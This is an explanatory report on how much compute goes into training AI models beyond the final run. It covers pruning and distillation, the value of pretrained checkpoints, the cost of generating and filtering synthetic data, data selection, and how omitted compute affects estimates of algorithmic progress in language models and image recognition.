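### Pruned model families

Pruning turns a large trained model into a smaller one by removing the parts that contribute least and then retraining what is left. For their Minitron models, Muralidharan and colleagues ran 1,024 samples of text through the parent model and ranked its components by how strongly they activated. They removed the lowest-ranked components and retrained the rest by distillation, with the parent as the teacher. The parent, Nemotron-4 15B, has 15.6 billion parameters and was trained on 8 trillion tokens. From it they made models with 8.3 and 4.2 billion parameters,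 using 94 billion tokens for each.

They report that each smaller model needed up to 40 times fewer tokens than training from scratch. The larger one is compared with Nemotron-3 8B, an earlier NVIDIA model trained on 3.8 trillion tokens, which took about 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP. The saving depends heavily on which compute the total includes.

| What the total for Minitron 8B includes | FLOP | Compared with Nemotron-3 8B |
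|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 4.7 × 10²¹ | 41× less |
| Retraining and the teacher's scoring | 7.6 × 10²¹ | 25× less |
| Retraining, scoring and the parent's pretraining | 7.6 × 10²³ | 3.9× more |

The last row understates the case for Minitron, which is the better model. It scores 63.8% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and university subjects, against 54.7% for Nemotron-3 8B. NVIDIA also wanted the parent model for its own sake. A fairer comparison is between the compute needed to make all three models with and without pruning. Muralidharan and colleagues report that pruning cuts this total, which includes the parent, by a factor of 1.8.

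Better pruning could hardly improve on 1.8. If every model trained from scratch would see the same number of tokens, and the smaller models were completely free once the parent existed, then

largest possible saving = combined size of all the models ÷ size of the parent

For Minitron, the limit is (15.6 + 8.3 + 4.2) ÷ 15.6, or 1.8. The family is already at this limit because retraining takes so little compute compared with training the parent.

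NVIDIA reports larger savings for its later methods, but the same limit applies to them. In *Nemotron Elastic*, Taghibakhshi, Sreenivas and colleagues (2025) trained a 12-billion-parameter reasoning model to contain working models with 9 and 6 billion parameters. The extra training took 110 billion tokens, and they report a saving of more than 360 times compared with training model families from scratch. That figure implies a baseline of about 20 trillion tokens for each of the two smaller models and doesn't count the parent's pretraining. With that pretraining included, the saving is about 2.2 times.

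*Star Elastic* (Taghibakhshi, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reports the same factor of 360 for a newer family of models. The parent has 30 billion parameters but uses 3.6 billion of them on each token, and the smaller models use 2.8 and 2.0 billion. Measured by active parameters, the largest possible saving for this family is a factor of 2.3.

Even the retraining figures can be incomplete. *LLM Pruning and Distillation in Practice* (2024), also from NVIDIA, lists 94 billion training tokens for models of about 4 billion parameters pruned from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. *UniComp* (2026), a comparison of compression methods, counts 194 billion because it includes the 100 billion tokens the developers first used to adapt the parent model to their own data. That adaptation took about 4.8 × 10²¹ FLOP, more than the 4.0 × 10²¹ for distilling one of the small models.

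### Charging for a checkpoint by what it would take to replace

All the totals so far count the compute that developers actually used to train a checkpoint. Another method is to estimate how much compute a run from scratch would need to reach the finished model's score, then subtract the compute used directly for fine-tuning or retraining. The remainder is the checkpoint's share. Counting the compute actually used is easier, but it can include a lot of training that did nothing to improve the score in question.

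Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Small LLMs*, trained a model with the 8-billion-parameter design of Llama 3.1 on 200 billion tokens, removed about half of the model, and retrained the rest on 50 billion more tokens. They also trained the smaller designs from scratch, once on the same 50 billion tokens and once on all 250 billion. The table gives average accuracy on eight benchmarks.

| What the pruning removed | Pruned and retrained | From scratch, 50 billion tokens | From scratch, 250 billion tokens |
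|---|---|---|---|
| Whole layers | 64.4% | 60.7% | 66.2% |
| Channels within layers | 66.3% | 59.9% | 67.5% |
| Individual weights | 68.1% | 61.6% | 67.2% |

Starting from the parent gave every pruned model a clear advantage over training from scratch on 50 billion tokens. But the models in the top two rows did worse than models of the same design trained from scratch on 250 billion tokens. Comparing runs by token count also understates the advantage of training from scratch, because the parent was larger and used more compute per token. Pretraining and retraining together took about 1.1 × 10²² FLOP, while training from scratch on 250 billion tokens took 6.8 × 10²¹, or 38% less. Replacing the parent would therefore have taken at most 5.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, compared with the 9.6 × 10²¹ used to train it.

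Removing individual weights, by setting half of them to zero, gave a different result. This leaves the model's shape unchanged, so chips that cannot skip zeros do as much arithmetic as for the full model. On such chips both routes take about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP, and pruning scored 0.9 points higher. Replacing the checkpoint would therefore take slightly more compute than was originally spent on it. Xu and colleagues think the remaining weights hold knowledge that extra training tokens cannot fully reproduce.

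The value of the parent also depends on how much of it is kept after pruning. When Xu and colleagues removed 81% of the weights by taking out whole layers, the pruned model was no better overall than a randomly initialised one trained on the same 50 billion tokens. The parent had taken 9.6 × 10²¹ FLOP to train, but replacing its contribution to the pruned model would have taken almost no extra compute. These results may not fully apply to NVIDIA's models, because Xu and colleagues describe their retraining as a form of continued pretraining, while NVIDIA uses distillation.

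### Effective data transferred

Developers rarely run such tests on large checkpoints, since training from scratch is the expense they want to avoid. Scaling laws for transfer offer a way to estimate the answer from smaller runs. At OpenAI, Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, pretrained models on 24 billion characters of English text and fine-tuned them on code in the programming language Python. They trained other models on Python alone. They defined the effective data transferred, D_T, as the extra Python that a model of the same size trained only on Python would have needed to match the fine-tuned model's loss. Their results fit the formula

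D_T = k × D_F^α × N^β

where D_F is the amount of fine-tuning data, here in characters, and N is the number of parameters without embeddings. For transfer from English to Python, k is 19,000, α is 0.18 and β is 0.38.

For a model with 40 million parameters fine-tuned on 300,000 characters of Python, the formula gives a D_T of 19,000 × 9.7 × 770, or about 140 million characters. Pretraining was therefore worth about 470 times as much Python as the model saw in fine-tuning. Hernandez and colleagues read a factor of about 1,000 off the measured curves for this case, so the formula is off by a factor of about two. The ratio of D_T to D_F shrinks as fine-tuning data grows, falling by a factor of 6.6 with ten times as much Python.

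The checkpoint's contribution looks much smaller when converted into compute. Models of the same size use the same compute per token, whatever the text. If both runs go through their data equally often, training on 140 million characters of Python takes about 0.6% of the compute of pretraining on 24 billion characters of English. English text is an inefficient way to learn Python, so a developer with plenty of Python could replace the checkpoint with very little compute.

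A developer without plenty of Python code could not replace the pretraining at all. When Hernandez and colleagues held the Python dataset fixed and made the models larger, those trained from scratch stopped improving, while the pretrained ones kept getting better. Beyond that point, no finite amount of compute can replace the pretraining unless someone produces more data. Many specialised tasks also have too little data, which is why developers fine-tune.

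Pretraining can even hurt performance. With very large Python datasets, the smallest models did better when trained from scratch than when pretrained on English first, an effect that Hernandez and colleagues call ossification. Matching such a fine-tuned model from scratch takes less compute than the fine-tuning did, so the checkpoint has negative value when measured by the compute it saves.

### How much the last part of pretraining is worth

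Hernandez and colleagues did not vary the length of pretraining. Barnett (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer*, did so with Pythia, a family of open models whose developers saved checkpoints throughout training. Barnett fine-tuned checkpoints of the 2.8-billion-parameter model on small samples of five datasets and fitted the formula

loss = (A × p^−r + G) × f^−s + E

Here p is the number of pretraining steps, f is the amount of fine-tuning data, and the other letters are fitted constants. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited fine-tuning data. G is the transfer gap, which sets how much loss remains for a given amount of fine-tuning data, no matter how long the model is pretrained. When G is large, extra pretraining soon stops helping, and only more fine-tuning data reduces the loss.

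Setting the losses of two checkpoints equal shows how much fine-tuning data the later part of pretraining replaces. If a short pretraining run has p₂ steps and a long one has p₁, then

f₂ ÷ f₁ = [(A × p₂^−r + G) ÷ (A × p₁^−r + G)]^(1/s)

The full Pythia run has 143,000 steps. According to Barnett's fitted constants, a developer who stopped pretraining after a tenth of them would need 1.9 times as much fine-tuning data to reach the same loss on a made-up encyclopedia as with the full run. The factor is 5.5 for a statistics textbook and 16 for a collection of company emails.

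For the encyclopedia, replacing the last nine tenths of pretraining would take far less compute than the 4.5 × 10²¹ FLOP or so originally used. A developer could do it by roughly doubling a tiny fine-tuning dataset, and all 750 of Barnett's fine-tuning runs together took only about 5 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. For recent mathematics papers, more fine-tuning data hardly lowered the loss, so the dataset would have to grow by a factor of tens of thousands, with a very wide margin of error. The later part of pretraining would therefore be very hard to replace for those papers.

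However, the formula does not give a credible estimate for a whole checkpoint. When extended back to no pretraining, it gives a factor of more than 10¹⁶ for the encyclopedia. Barnett also tested only one model size and very small fine-tuning sets, and warns against applying the results to much larger models.

### The effect of the score and the date

Replacing a checkpoint is likely to take less compute than training it originally did if the developer trained it for longer than the later task requires. *EvoLM* (2025), a study of models with up to 4 billion parameters, finds that general pretraining beyond about 80 to 160 tokens per parameter stops helping later training on specific subjects and sometimes harms it. *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling* (2025) describes a similar levelling-off in continued pretraining. Qwen2.5-32B was trained on about 550 tokens per parameter.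 If the upper limit from *EvoLM* held at that size, which is uncertain, a checkpoint trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP, still 100,000 times the compute of the fine-tuning run, would have worked just as well for s1.

The compute needed to replace a checkpoint also falls as the checkpoint ages. If the compute needed for a given score halves every eight months, a developer today could replace a two-year-old checkpoint with an eighth of the original compute. This makes replacement compute awkward to use in studies of algorithmic progress, because the analyst would need it to calculate the rate of progress but couldn't calculate it without already knowing that rate.

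The result also depends on which benchmark is used to compare models. Epoch AI compared Qwen2.5 models fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's outputs with models trained without such outputs. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the fine-tuned models matched others that had used several times more pretraining compute. On MATH, a set of competition problems, they matched models that had used orders of magnitude more. Judged by these scores, training an equally capable model from scratch could take far more compute than training the checkpoint did. But part of the fine-tuned models' performance came from DeepSeek-R1, and the compute needed to replace them does not separate the teacher's contribution from the checkpoint's.

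For a narrow skill, a newer model can make a checkpoint appear replaceable with very little compute. Limite, the small mathematics model trained from scratch, scored well above s1 on a later edition of the AIME, using about 1/2,000 of the direct compute that Qwen2.5-32B took. But Limite also has upstream compute, and an analyst who counts a checkpoint as the compute needed to replace it still has to decide how much of that to include.

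## How much compute goes into synthetic, filtered and extra data?

Preparing training data can take almost no compute, or hundreds of times as much as training on it. The amount depends mostly on whether a model filtered, rewrote or wrote the data, and on how large that model was.

| Data input | What a model does to it | Upstream compute | Other main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| More human text | Nothing | Almost none | Writing, collecting and licensing |
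| Filtered human text | Reads and scores every candidate page | Small per page, but discarded pages also count | Collecting far more text than training uses |
| Rewritten human text | Reads a page and writes a new version | Moderate to large | Writing the original |
| Model-written text | Writes from a prompt | Moderate to very large | Designing prompts and checking results |

Extra human text adds to direct compute, because the student trains on more tokens, but it adds almost no upstream compute. It can still be expensive because of human labour, which a FLOP total doesn't include. Developers pay doctors, mathematicians and programmers to write questions with worked answers, and by one estimate the labelling companies Scale AI and Surge AI each had revenue of about $1 billion in 2025.

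### The compute needed to write a token

A teacher with N_T parameters uses about 2 × N_T FLOP to write a token, the same as to score one, and a student with N_S parameters uses about 6 × N_S each time it trains on it. If the developer keeps a share k of what the teacher writes, and the student goes through the result E times, then

generation compute ÷ training compute = N_T ÷ (3 × N_S × E × k)

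Suppose a 70-billion-parameter teacher writes text for a 7-billion-parameter student, the developer discards half of it, and the student trains twice on the rest. The ratio of the teacher's compute to the student's direct compute is 70 ÷ (3 × 7 × 2 × 0.5), or about 3.3, so the student accounts for less than a quarter of the total. If the developer kept all the text and trained the student on it four times, the ratio would fall to about 0.8.

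The formula leaves out the compute used to train the teacher and the compute the teacher uses to read its input. The second omission matters for rewritten text, because a teacher that rewrites a page at the same length has to process both the original and the new version, which doubles the compute.

Checking synthetic text can take more compute than writing it. *Human or Synthetic?* (2026) gives the cost of a dataset of helpful answers that an 8-billion-parameter model wrote and Qwen3-32B judged in pairs. Writing the answers cost $15.56, and judging them cost $1,052.67. Judging used about 30 times as many FLOP as writing, mostly because the judge generated about 12,000 tokens for each pair.

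FLOP counts also understate how much hardware time it takes to generate text. In *Rephrasing the Web* (2024), a 7-billion-parameter model rewrote web pages into 85 billion tokens of new text. Processing the original pages and generating the new text took roughly 2.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, about the same as training a 1.3-billion-parameter model on 300 billion tokens. But the rewriting took about 25,000 GPU hours and the training about 6,000. A model generates text one token at a time, so the chip is idle much of the time while weights load from memory, whereas in training the model processes whole passages at once.

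The paper argues that for a 13-billion-parameter model, which takes about 30,000 GPU hours to train, a three- to tenfold cut in training would save enough compute in a single run to offset the rewriting. By its own figures, the cut would have to be at least sixfold. With a smaller cut, the developer would need to train several models on the same text or generate it with less compute. The paper estimates that a 1.8-billion-parameter rewriter would be three times as fast and that better inference software could speed up rewriting by another factor of three to five.

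### Self-play in AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that DeepMind published in 2017, made all of its training data by playing against itself. Before each move, a search procedure used the program's neural network to explore possible continuations. The network then learned to predict the moves the search favored and the winner of the game.

Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that choosing one move took about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP, while training on the resulting position took about 10¹¹ FLOP. Generating the data therefore took about 540 times as much compute as one training pass over it.

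The size of the search explains this ratio. The programmer Pascutto (2017) calculated in *Zero performance*, a message to a computer Go mailing list, that the 1,600 simulations behind each move meant about 1,600 runs of the network. Training on a position takes about as much compute as three forward passes, and 1,600 ÷ 3 is about 533. Under the formula above, a network that generated its own data without search would have a ratio of one third.

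Comparisons of training compute over time usually include self-play in the totals for AlphaGo Zero and its successor AlphaZero. The total for AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier, includes nothing for data, because people took and labelled its photographs. Much of the apparent growth in compute between these systems therefore reflects a switch from data made by people to data generated by computers. Erben and colleagues would count self-play because its value depends on the network being trained, but they would leave out reusable synthetic text.

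### Filtering the web with a small classifier

FineWeb-Edu is a collection of 1.3 trillion tokens of educational web text. According to *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024), its developers had Llama-3-70B score 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, then trained a small classifier to imitate those scores. Running the classifier on the full 15 trillion tokens of web text took 6,000 H100 GPU-hours. A model trained on the filtered text needed almost ten times fewer tokens to match the final MMLU score of a model trained on Matrix, another open dataset.

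Using the large model only to train the classifier saved a lot of compute. Llama-3-70B would have used about 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP to read all 15 trillion tokens itself. At an assumed 40% of full speed, the classifier's 6,000 hours come to about 9 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than 1/200 as much. *LittleLearner* (2026), which filters FineWeb-Edu further to keep only primary-school material, uses small classifiers for a similar reason, because labelling the whole dataset with Google's Gemini Flash would have cost about $46 million.

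Divided over the 1.3 trillion tokens that survived, the classifier used about 6.6 × 10⁹ FLOP per token. This is what a model with 1.1 billion parameters uses to train on a token once. For a student that makes one pass over the data,

filtering compute ÷ training compute ≈ 1.1 billion ÷ N_S

Filtering adds about 14% to the compute of a student with 8 billion parameters, but more than doubles the total for one with fewer than 1.1 billion. The true figures are probably lower, because small classifiers often run well below 40% of a chip's full speed.

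Developers also use compute to decide where to set the filter. For the dataset in *Nemotron-CC*, Su, Kong and colleagues at NVIDIA (2024) combined three classifiers, two of them trained on scores from models with up to 340 billion parameters. They sorted web pages into 20 quality groups, then tested each group by training a partly finished 8-billion-parameter model on 50 billion more tokens, about a third of them from that group. Twenty such tests would take 4.8 × 10²² FLOP, as much as training a model of that size on 1 trillion tokens.

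### Rewriting trillions of tokens

Nemotron-CC also contains about 1.9 trillion synthetic tokens. Mistral NeMo, a model with 12 billion parameters, rewrote low-quality pages in the style of an encyclopedia. It also produced summaries, lists of facts, and questions with answers from high-quality pages. Su and colleagues report the amounts of input and output text, which is enough to estimate the compute.

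Generating 1.87 trillion tokens takes 2 × 12 billion × 1.87 trillion, or 4.5 × 10²² FLOP. The model also processed the 403 billion tokens of low-quality text once and the 451 billion tokens of high-quality text five times, once for each kind of output, which takes another 6.4 × 10²² FLOP. The total is about 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP, more than half of it for processing the input. The estimate may be a little high, since the question-and-answer texts seem to include the pages they came from.

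Su and colleagues trained two 8-billion-parameter models. They trained one for 1 trillion tokens on a blend built around a high-quality subset of the dataset. The questions and answers are the only synthetic part of that subset. They trained the other for 15 trillion tokens on a mix that drew on the full dataset.

| Training run | Direct compute | Rewriting compute | Added to direct compute | MMLU | MMLU of the comparison model |
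|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion tokens | 4.8 × 10²² | 2.3 × 10²² | 48% | 59.0 | 53.4 (DCLM data) |
| 15 trillion tokens | 7.2 × 10²³ | 1.1 × 10²³ | 15% | 70.3 | 65.3 (Llama 3.1 8B) |

The models in each comparison were the same size and trained on the same number of tokens, so their direct compute was equal. To equalise full compute in the shorter comparison, the DCLM model, which used another filtered web dataset, would have to train on about 1.5 trillion tokens. In the longer comparison, Llama 3.1 8B would train on only 15% more tokens, which probably would not close a five-point gap.

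NVIDIA has since switched to a rewriting model that needs less compute. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes 2.1 trillion new tokens rewritten by Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses about 3 billion of its parameters on each token. Writing that text took about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a quarter of what Mistral NeMo would have needed.

### Larger writers and better data

More generation compute does not reliably produce better training data. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) had models of different sizes rewrite the same web text. They trained a new 1.2-billion-parameter model on each version, using 21 billion tokens, half of them synthetic, and averaged its scores on 12 benchmarks.

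When Google's Gemma 3 models rewrote pages as mathematics problems, a student model trained on the results scored 15.3 with the 1-billion-parameter version and 14.8 with the 27-billion-parameter version. The difference was also small for a larger student with 6.2 billion parameters, which scored 16.9 with the 1-billion-parameter version and 16.7 with the 27-billion-parameter one. A rewriting model with 270 million parameters was clearly too small, and one complicated prompt, which asks the model to plan before rewriting, worked better with 4 billion parameters than with 1 billion.

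Niklaus and colleagues used these results to build FinePhrase, and compared the chip time with that of earlier synthetic datasets.

| Dataset | Writer | Tokens | H100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmopedia | Mixtral 8x7B | 25 billion | over 10,000 |
| SYNTH | Fine-tuned models | 80 billion | 4,000 |
| REWIRE | Llama 3.3 70B | 400 billion | about 352,000 |
| FinePhrase | SmolLM2 1.7B | 486 billion | about 14,700 |

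An analyst who counted the actual compute used to make a model's training data would add 24 times as much for REWIRE as for FinePhrase, even though FinePhrase is larger and gave better scores. The compute used to make a dataset is therefore a poor guide to how much the dataset contributes. The student models in these tests were small and trained briefly, so using a large model to write the data might still help a much larger student.

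Published figures differ even for the same dataset. *It's All Training*, the paper that introduced SYNTH, reports 6,145 H100 hours for producing the final corpus, about 50% more than the figure in the comparison. Gemini wrote 133 million tokens of examples for the helper models, which then wrote the corpus from about 58,000 Wikipedia articles.

The same paper trained three models of about 600 million parameters on different pretraining data. The SYNTH model took 843 chip hours to train, compared with 945 for the model trained on Wikipedia and 1,019 for the one trained on educational PDF files. It answered 42% of multiple-choice questions correctly, while the other two answered 26% and 25% correctly. Adding a quarter of the time spent generating the SYNTH corpus brings that model's total to 2,379 hours, about two and a half times as much as either of the others. If no other model had shared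 the corpus, the total would be about 7,000 hours.

The gap in scores is large, and both web models were at chance on MMLU, so more training at this scale might not have helped them much. But the experiment matches only direct compute. SYNTH's format also resembles the tests, while the web models had to learn to answer multiple-choice questions in a short additional training stage.

### What developers disclose

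Synthetic text written largely from scratch became popular with Microsoft's Phi-1.5, a 1.3-billion-parameter model from 2023. According to *It's All Training*, Phi-1.5 was trained mainly on synthetic textbooks and matched the scores of much larger models. Cosmopedia was an open version of the same approach. Relying on one kind of text made the data repetitive, and later Phi models brought back selected web pages.

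Large developers now make synthetic data mostly by rewriting existing text. *It's All Training* lists Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, among recent models that depend on this method. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes over 8 trillion synthetic tokens made for a 20-trillion-token training mix, including about 6.5 trillion tokens of rewritten web text. The compute used is hard to estimate without knowing the size of the model that generated the tokens. Generating 8 trillion tokens would take about 5 × 10²² FLOP with a 3-billion-parameter model and over 10²⁴ FLOP with a 70-billion-parameter model.

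Developers can train on public synthetic data without spending the compute to generate it. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) lists about 1 trillion tokens of NVIDIA's synthetic text and code in its training mix, each used twice and together making up about 9% of training. A rule that counts only a developer's own operations would leave out the compute NVIDIA spent generating those tokens, so it would record less compute for this model than for an identical one trained by NVIDIA.

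### Selection that takes more compute than it saves

In fine-tuning, choosing the data can take longer than training on all of it. Yin and Rush (2024), in *Compute-Constrained Data Selection*, count selection and training against a single compute budget. They fine-tuned over 600 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, using a pool of about 100 million tokens of instructions and answers. Each selection method ranks the examples by how useful they should be for a target task, and the model trains on the highest-ranked ones.

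| Method | How it ranks examples | Selection compute (FLOP) | Compared with training a 7-billion model on the whole pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | Words shared with the target task | 10⁸ | almost nothing |
| Embedding | Similar meaning, judged by a small model | 4.4 × 10¹⁶ | 1% |
| Perplexity | How well a 7-billion model predicts the text | 1.5 × 10¹⁸ | 33% |
| LESS | Whether training on the example would help the target task | 8.3 × 10¹⁸ | 176% |

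LESS takes so much compute because it needs some preliminary training and a backward pass for every example in the pool, including those it rejects. Using it to select 5% of the data and then training a 7-billion-parameter model on that selection would take almost twice as much compute as training on all the data.

The ranking of the methods reverses when the budget includes the compute used to select data. When Yin and Rush counted only training, LESS consistently gave the best models. When they also counted selection, word matching and embeddings gave the best models at 7 and 13 billion parameters. LESS and perplexity became worthwhile only at 70 billion parameters, with a 7-billion-parameter model still selecting the data. Extrapolating from their results, Yin and Rush estimate that the model being trained must be about 5 times as large as the selecting model for perplexity to be worthwhile,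 and about 10 times as large for LESS.

LESS can reuse most of its calculations when a developer selects data for several tasks from one pool. Even then, with a 7-billion-parameter model doing the selection, it matched the best alternatives only at 10 tasks and beat them at 20.

Later work also uses a budget, but not always the same one. *Computational Budget Should Be Considered in Data Selection* (2025) chooses both which examples to use and how many, within a fixed number of training steps. That limit covers training on the chosen examples but not the search for them. *Unifying Data, Memory, and Compute Efficiency in LLM training* (2026), a survey, keeps Yin and Rush's broader budget and concludes that compute-heavy selection is worthwhile only when enough training follows.

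### Seven years of recipes and datasets

An experiment published in September 2026 tried to measure how much of the progress in pretraining came from data. For each year from 2019 to 2025, the researchers chose one public dataset and one openly published training recipe, which includes the model's design, the optimiser that adjusts its weights, and settings such as the learning rate. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo-2. The datasets run from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, to Ultra-FineWeb, a heavily filtered selection from the whole web.

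They trained models from scratch at five compute budgets between 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁹ FLOP. At each budget they tried several model sizes and kept the one with the lowest loss on held-out text from the same dataset. Losses on different datasets are not comparable, so they compared the models by their average score on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice. All the models used GPT-2's tokeniser and a 2,048-token context. The researchers tuned the learning rate and repeated each run behind the main results at least three times with different random starting points.

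The compute-efficiency gain compares the 10¹⁹ FLOP used for the 2019 version with the smallest budget at which a newer version reached the same score. Better data gave a gain of 12 and better recipes a gain of 3.7.

| What changed from 2019 to 2025 | Gain over six years | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | 12× | 1.51× |
| Recipe | 3.7× | 1.24× |
| Both | about 15× | 1.57× |

The separate gains would multiply to 44 if they were independent, but changing both gave only about 15. The researchers nevertheless describe them as mostly independent. They trained all 49 combinations of recipe and dataset at 3.16 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, and a model with one fixed effect per recipe plus one per dataset explained 88% of the variation in scores, but they ran each combination only once. If the combined figure is right, the 2025 recipe adds a factor of only about 1.25 once the 2025 data is in place, while the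 new data still adds a factor of about 4 on top of the new recipe, so the data contributes more whichever is changed first.

Models trained on the Pile, a varied dataset with many scientific papers and legal documents, did worse than those trained on OpenWebText, probably because the benchmarks reward ordinary English prose. The GPT-NeoX recipe did worse than GPT-2's at the largest budget, even though it had a lower loss on held-out educational text. These two estimates rely on extrapolation. The researchers warn that the uncertainty about recipes is larger than the error bars show, because small changes in the learning rate can affect the scores.

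The largest problem is scale, since DeepSeek-R1 took about 400,000 times as much compute as the biggest of these runs. Many recipe improvements matter only for large models or long texts, and some of the most important ones keep large training runs from failing, a benefit that can't be measured in a small run. Small models may also benefit more from clean data because they have little capacity to waste. A large model can make use of mediocre text, and strict filtering can leave so little text that the model has to train on the same pages dozens of times.

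This probably explains part of the gap between 1.57 and the yearly factor of 2.8 implied by a halving time of eight months. The experiment also leaves out better tokenisers, synthetic data, expert-written data and reinforcement learning, which has produced many of the gains since 2024.

### The filtering compute missing from the experiment

The experiment counts the compute for each run as 6 × parameters × tokens and leaves out the compute used to prepare the data. In 2019, Reddit users did the filtering, but by 2025 developers were training classifiers to predict which pages would improve a model. Part of the gain from data therefore reflects work that moved from people to computers.

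At the scale of the experiment, the compute used for filtering could offset the entire gain from data. A twelvefold gain means that a model trained on the 2025 data needed only about 8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to match the one trained on the 2019 data. At 20 tokens per parameter, such a model has about 83 million parameters. Running a filter like FineWeb-Edu's on only the text the model used would take about 13 times as much compute as training the model. Filtering and training together would then take slightly more than the 10¹⁹ FLOP used with the 2019 data.

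For a student with 8 billion parameters, the same filter would reduce a gain of 12 to about 10.5, and for the largest models it would make almost no difference. Ultra-FineWeb's filter may also have used less compute than FineWeb-Edu's. Uncounted filtering compute therefore matters a great deal for this measurement but probably little for the effect of filtering on large training runs. The exception would be a dataset whose developers ran many training experiments to choose a filter, as NVIDIA did.

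### Is most algorithmic progress really data progress?

A researcher who trains language models had argued much the same in 2025, from experience and without measurements. The researcher claimed that people credit algorithms for any progress that compute does not explain, when most of it comes from better data. The main example is Qwen3, which performs far better than Llama 2, from 2023, despite a very similar design and training set-up. The researcher also argued that a model as large as GPT-4 but trained on GPT-3's data would be much worse than GPT-4. Nobody releases such models, so the contribution of data is easy to overlook.

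Another part of the argument is that developers increasingly buy or generate examples of the tasks that benchmarks test, so newer models resemble students coached for a particular exam. Llama 2 may still know more than they do about obscure internet forums, but no benchmark measures that. On this view, there have still been some real advances in algorithms, above all the reinforcement learning behind reasoning models, though that also requires suitable training problems.

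One objection draws on a study that traced language-model progress to specific changes in algorithms. These changes accounted for about 6,900-fold of an estimated 22,000-fold gain, which seems to leave a factor of only three for data over more than a decade. But the study measured gains by how well models predict a fixed body of text. That measure captures little of the benefit of data that teaches a model to solve mathematics problems, so the study's result is compatible with the claim being challenged. One co-author also rejected the idea that the remaining factor of three must come from data. Much of the gain from algorithms appeared only in large models, which again suggests that the 2026 experiment understates that gain.

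Other critics accept the claim but think it changes little, because models improve either way. It is less clear whether data can keep improving them. Developers can filter the web only so far, and further gains would have to come from new text written by experts or models. Some expect companies to keep finding skills their models lack and building data to teach them, with AI doing more and more of that work.

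When counting compute, where the better data came from matters more than what it is called. Niklaus and colleagues list Qwen3 among the models pretrained on hundreds of billions of synthetic tokens. Qwen3's lead over Llama 2 therefore reflects a combination of better data selection, human work and the output of other models, and there is not enough public information to separate their effects.

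## How far does omitted compute inflate measured progress in image recognition?

Omitted upstream compute doesn't inflate the best-known estimate of progress in image recognition, because none of the models behind that estimate used a teacher, a pretrained checkpoint or outside images. Many later models use at least one of these, and counting only direct compute can understate such a model's total training compute by a factor of two to about three hundred.

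Researchers usually measure progress in image recognition on ImageNet, a collection of photographs that people sorted into categories. The standard version has 1.28 million training images in 1,000 categories. Top-1 accuracy is the share of test images for which a classifier's first guess is right, and top-5 accuracy is the share for which the right answer is among its first five guesses. The usual starting point is AlexNet, the neural network that won the ImageNet contest in 2012, because it set off the current wave of interest in such networks.

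### Forty-four times less compute than AlexNet

Hernandez and Brown based their 44-fold gain on 15 published designs that they retrained, including AlexNet, and on figures from the developers of a sixteenth, EfficientNet-B0. The target was AlexNet's top-5 accuracy of 79.1%. AlexNet needed 90 passes through the training images to reach it, while EfficientNet-B0 needed 4 and used about half as many operations per image. Together these savings account for the 44-fold gain, which means that the compute required halved every 16 months over seven years. At a harder target, the 92.9% accuracy of the 2015 network ResNet-50, the gain was 10-fold and the halving time was 17 months.

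All the models started from random weights and learned from ImageNet alone, and the paper describes no teacher. Upstream compute was therefore zero at both ends of the trend, so omitting it introduces no bias. OpenAI's *Algorithmic Efficiency SOTA Submissions* (2020), a public list meant to continue the measurement, had a rule against using images, captions or other data from outside ImageNet. The rule didn't mention teachers, so a student whose teacher had also trained only on ImageNet could apparently have entered with only its direct compute counted.

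Hernandez and Brown count only the final training run, so their estimate leaves out the automated architecture search that produced EfficientNet's design by trying out many candidate networks. EfficientNet-B0 needed 56% of the compute of the previous record-holder, ShuffleNet v2, so training even one extra candidate of the same size to the same accuracy would have cancelled the saving. But omitting the search hardly affects the trend, because if it ends at ShuffleNet v2 in June 2018, efficiency improves 25-fold in six years and the compute needed still halves about every 16 months.

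Choices about the training runs themselves affect the measured gain more than omitted compute does. AlexNet had reached 78.8% accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data, and if its developers had stopped there, the measured gain would have been 30-fold instead of 44-fold. Hernandez and Brown also smoothed the schedule that lowers the learning rate during training, which often made later models look two to four times more efficient.

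### A separate term for outside images

ImageNet-only comparisons leave out many of the most accurate classifiers. ResNeXt-101 WSL learned from 3.5 billion Instagram images labelled with hashtags, and two Google models, BiT-L and ViT-H/14, learned from a private collection of 300 million. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, included such models by treating compute and data as separate inputs. They collected results for more than a hundred published classifiers and fitted a formula in which top-1 accuracy is the product of two factors:

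accuracy = s(C) × s(D), where s(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−x)

C = 0.889 + 0.159 × years since 2012 + 0.154 × ln(compute ÷ AlexNet's compute)

D = 1.783 + 0.019 × years since 2012 + 0.063 × ln(training images ÷ 1.28 million)

Both factors lie between 0 and 1, so each limits the accuracy the other can produce. The coefficients on years measure algorithmic progress, the improvement that neither more compute nor more images explains. In C, one year has about the same effect as multiplying compute by 2.8. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that the compute needed for a given accuracy halves every nine months, with a 95% interval from 4 to 25 months. The yearly improvement in the use of data was too small to distinguish from zero.

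Hernandez and Brown's figure of 16 months falls within that interval. Erdil and Besiroglu attribute the difference to the easy target that AlexNet sets and to faster software libraries, which they think also helped the retrained version of AlexNet. Upstream compute can't have affected the 16-month figure, because the models behind it used none.

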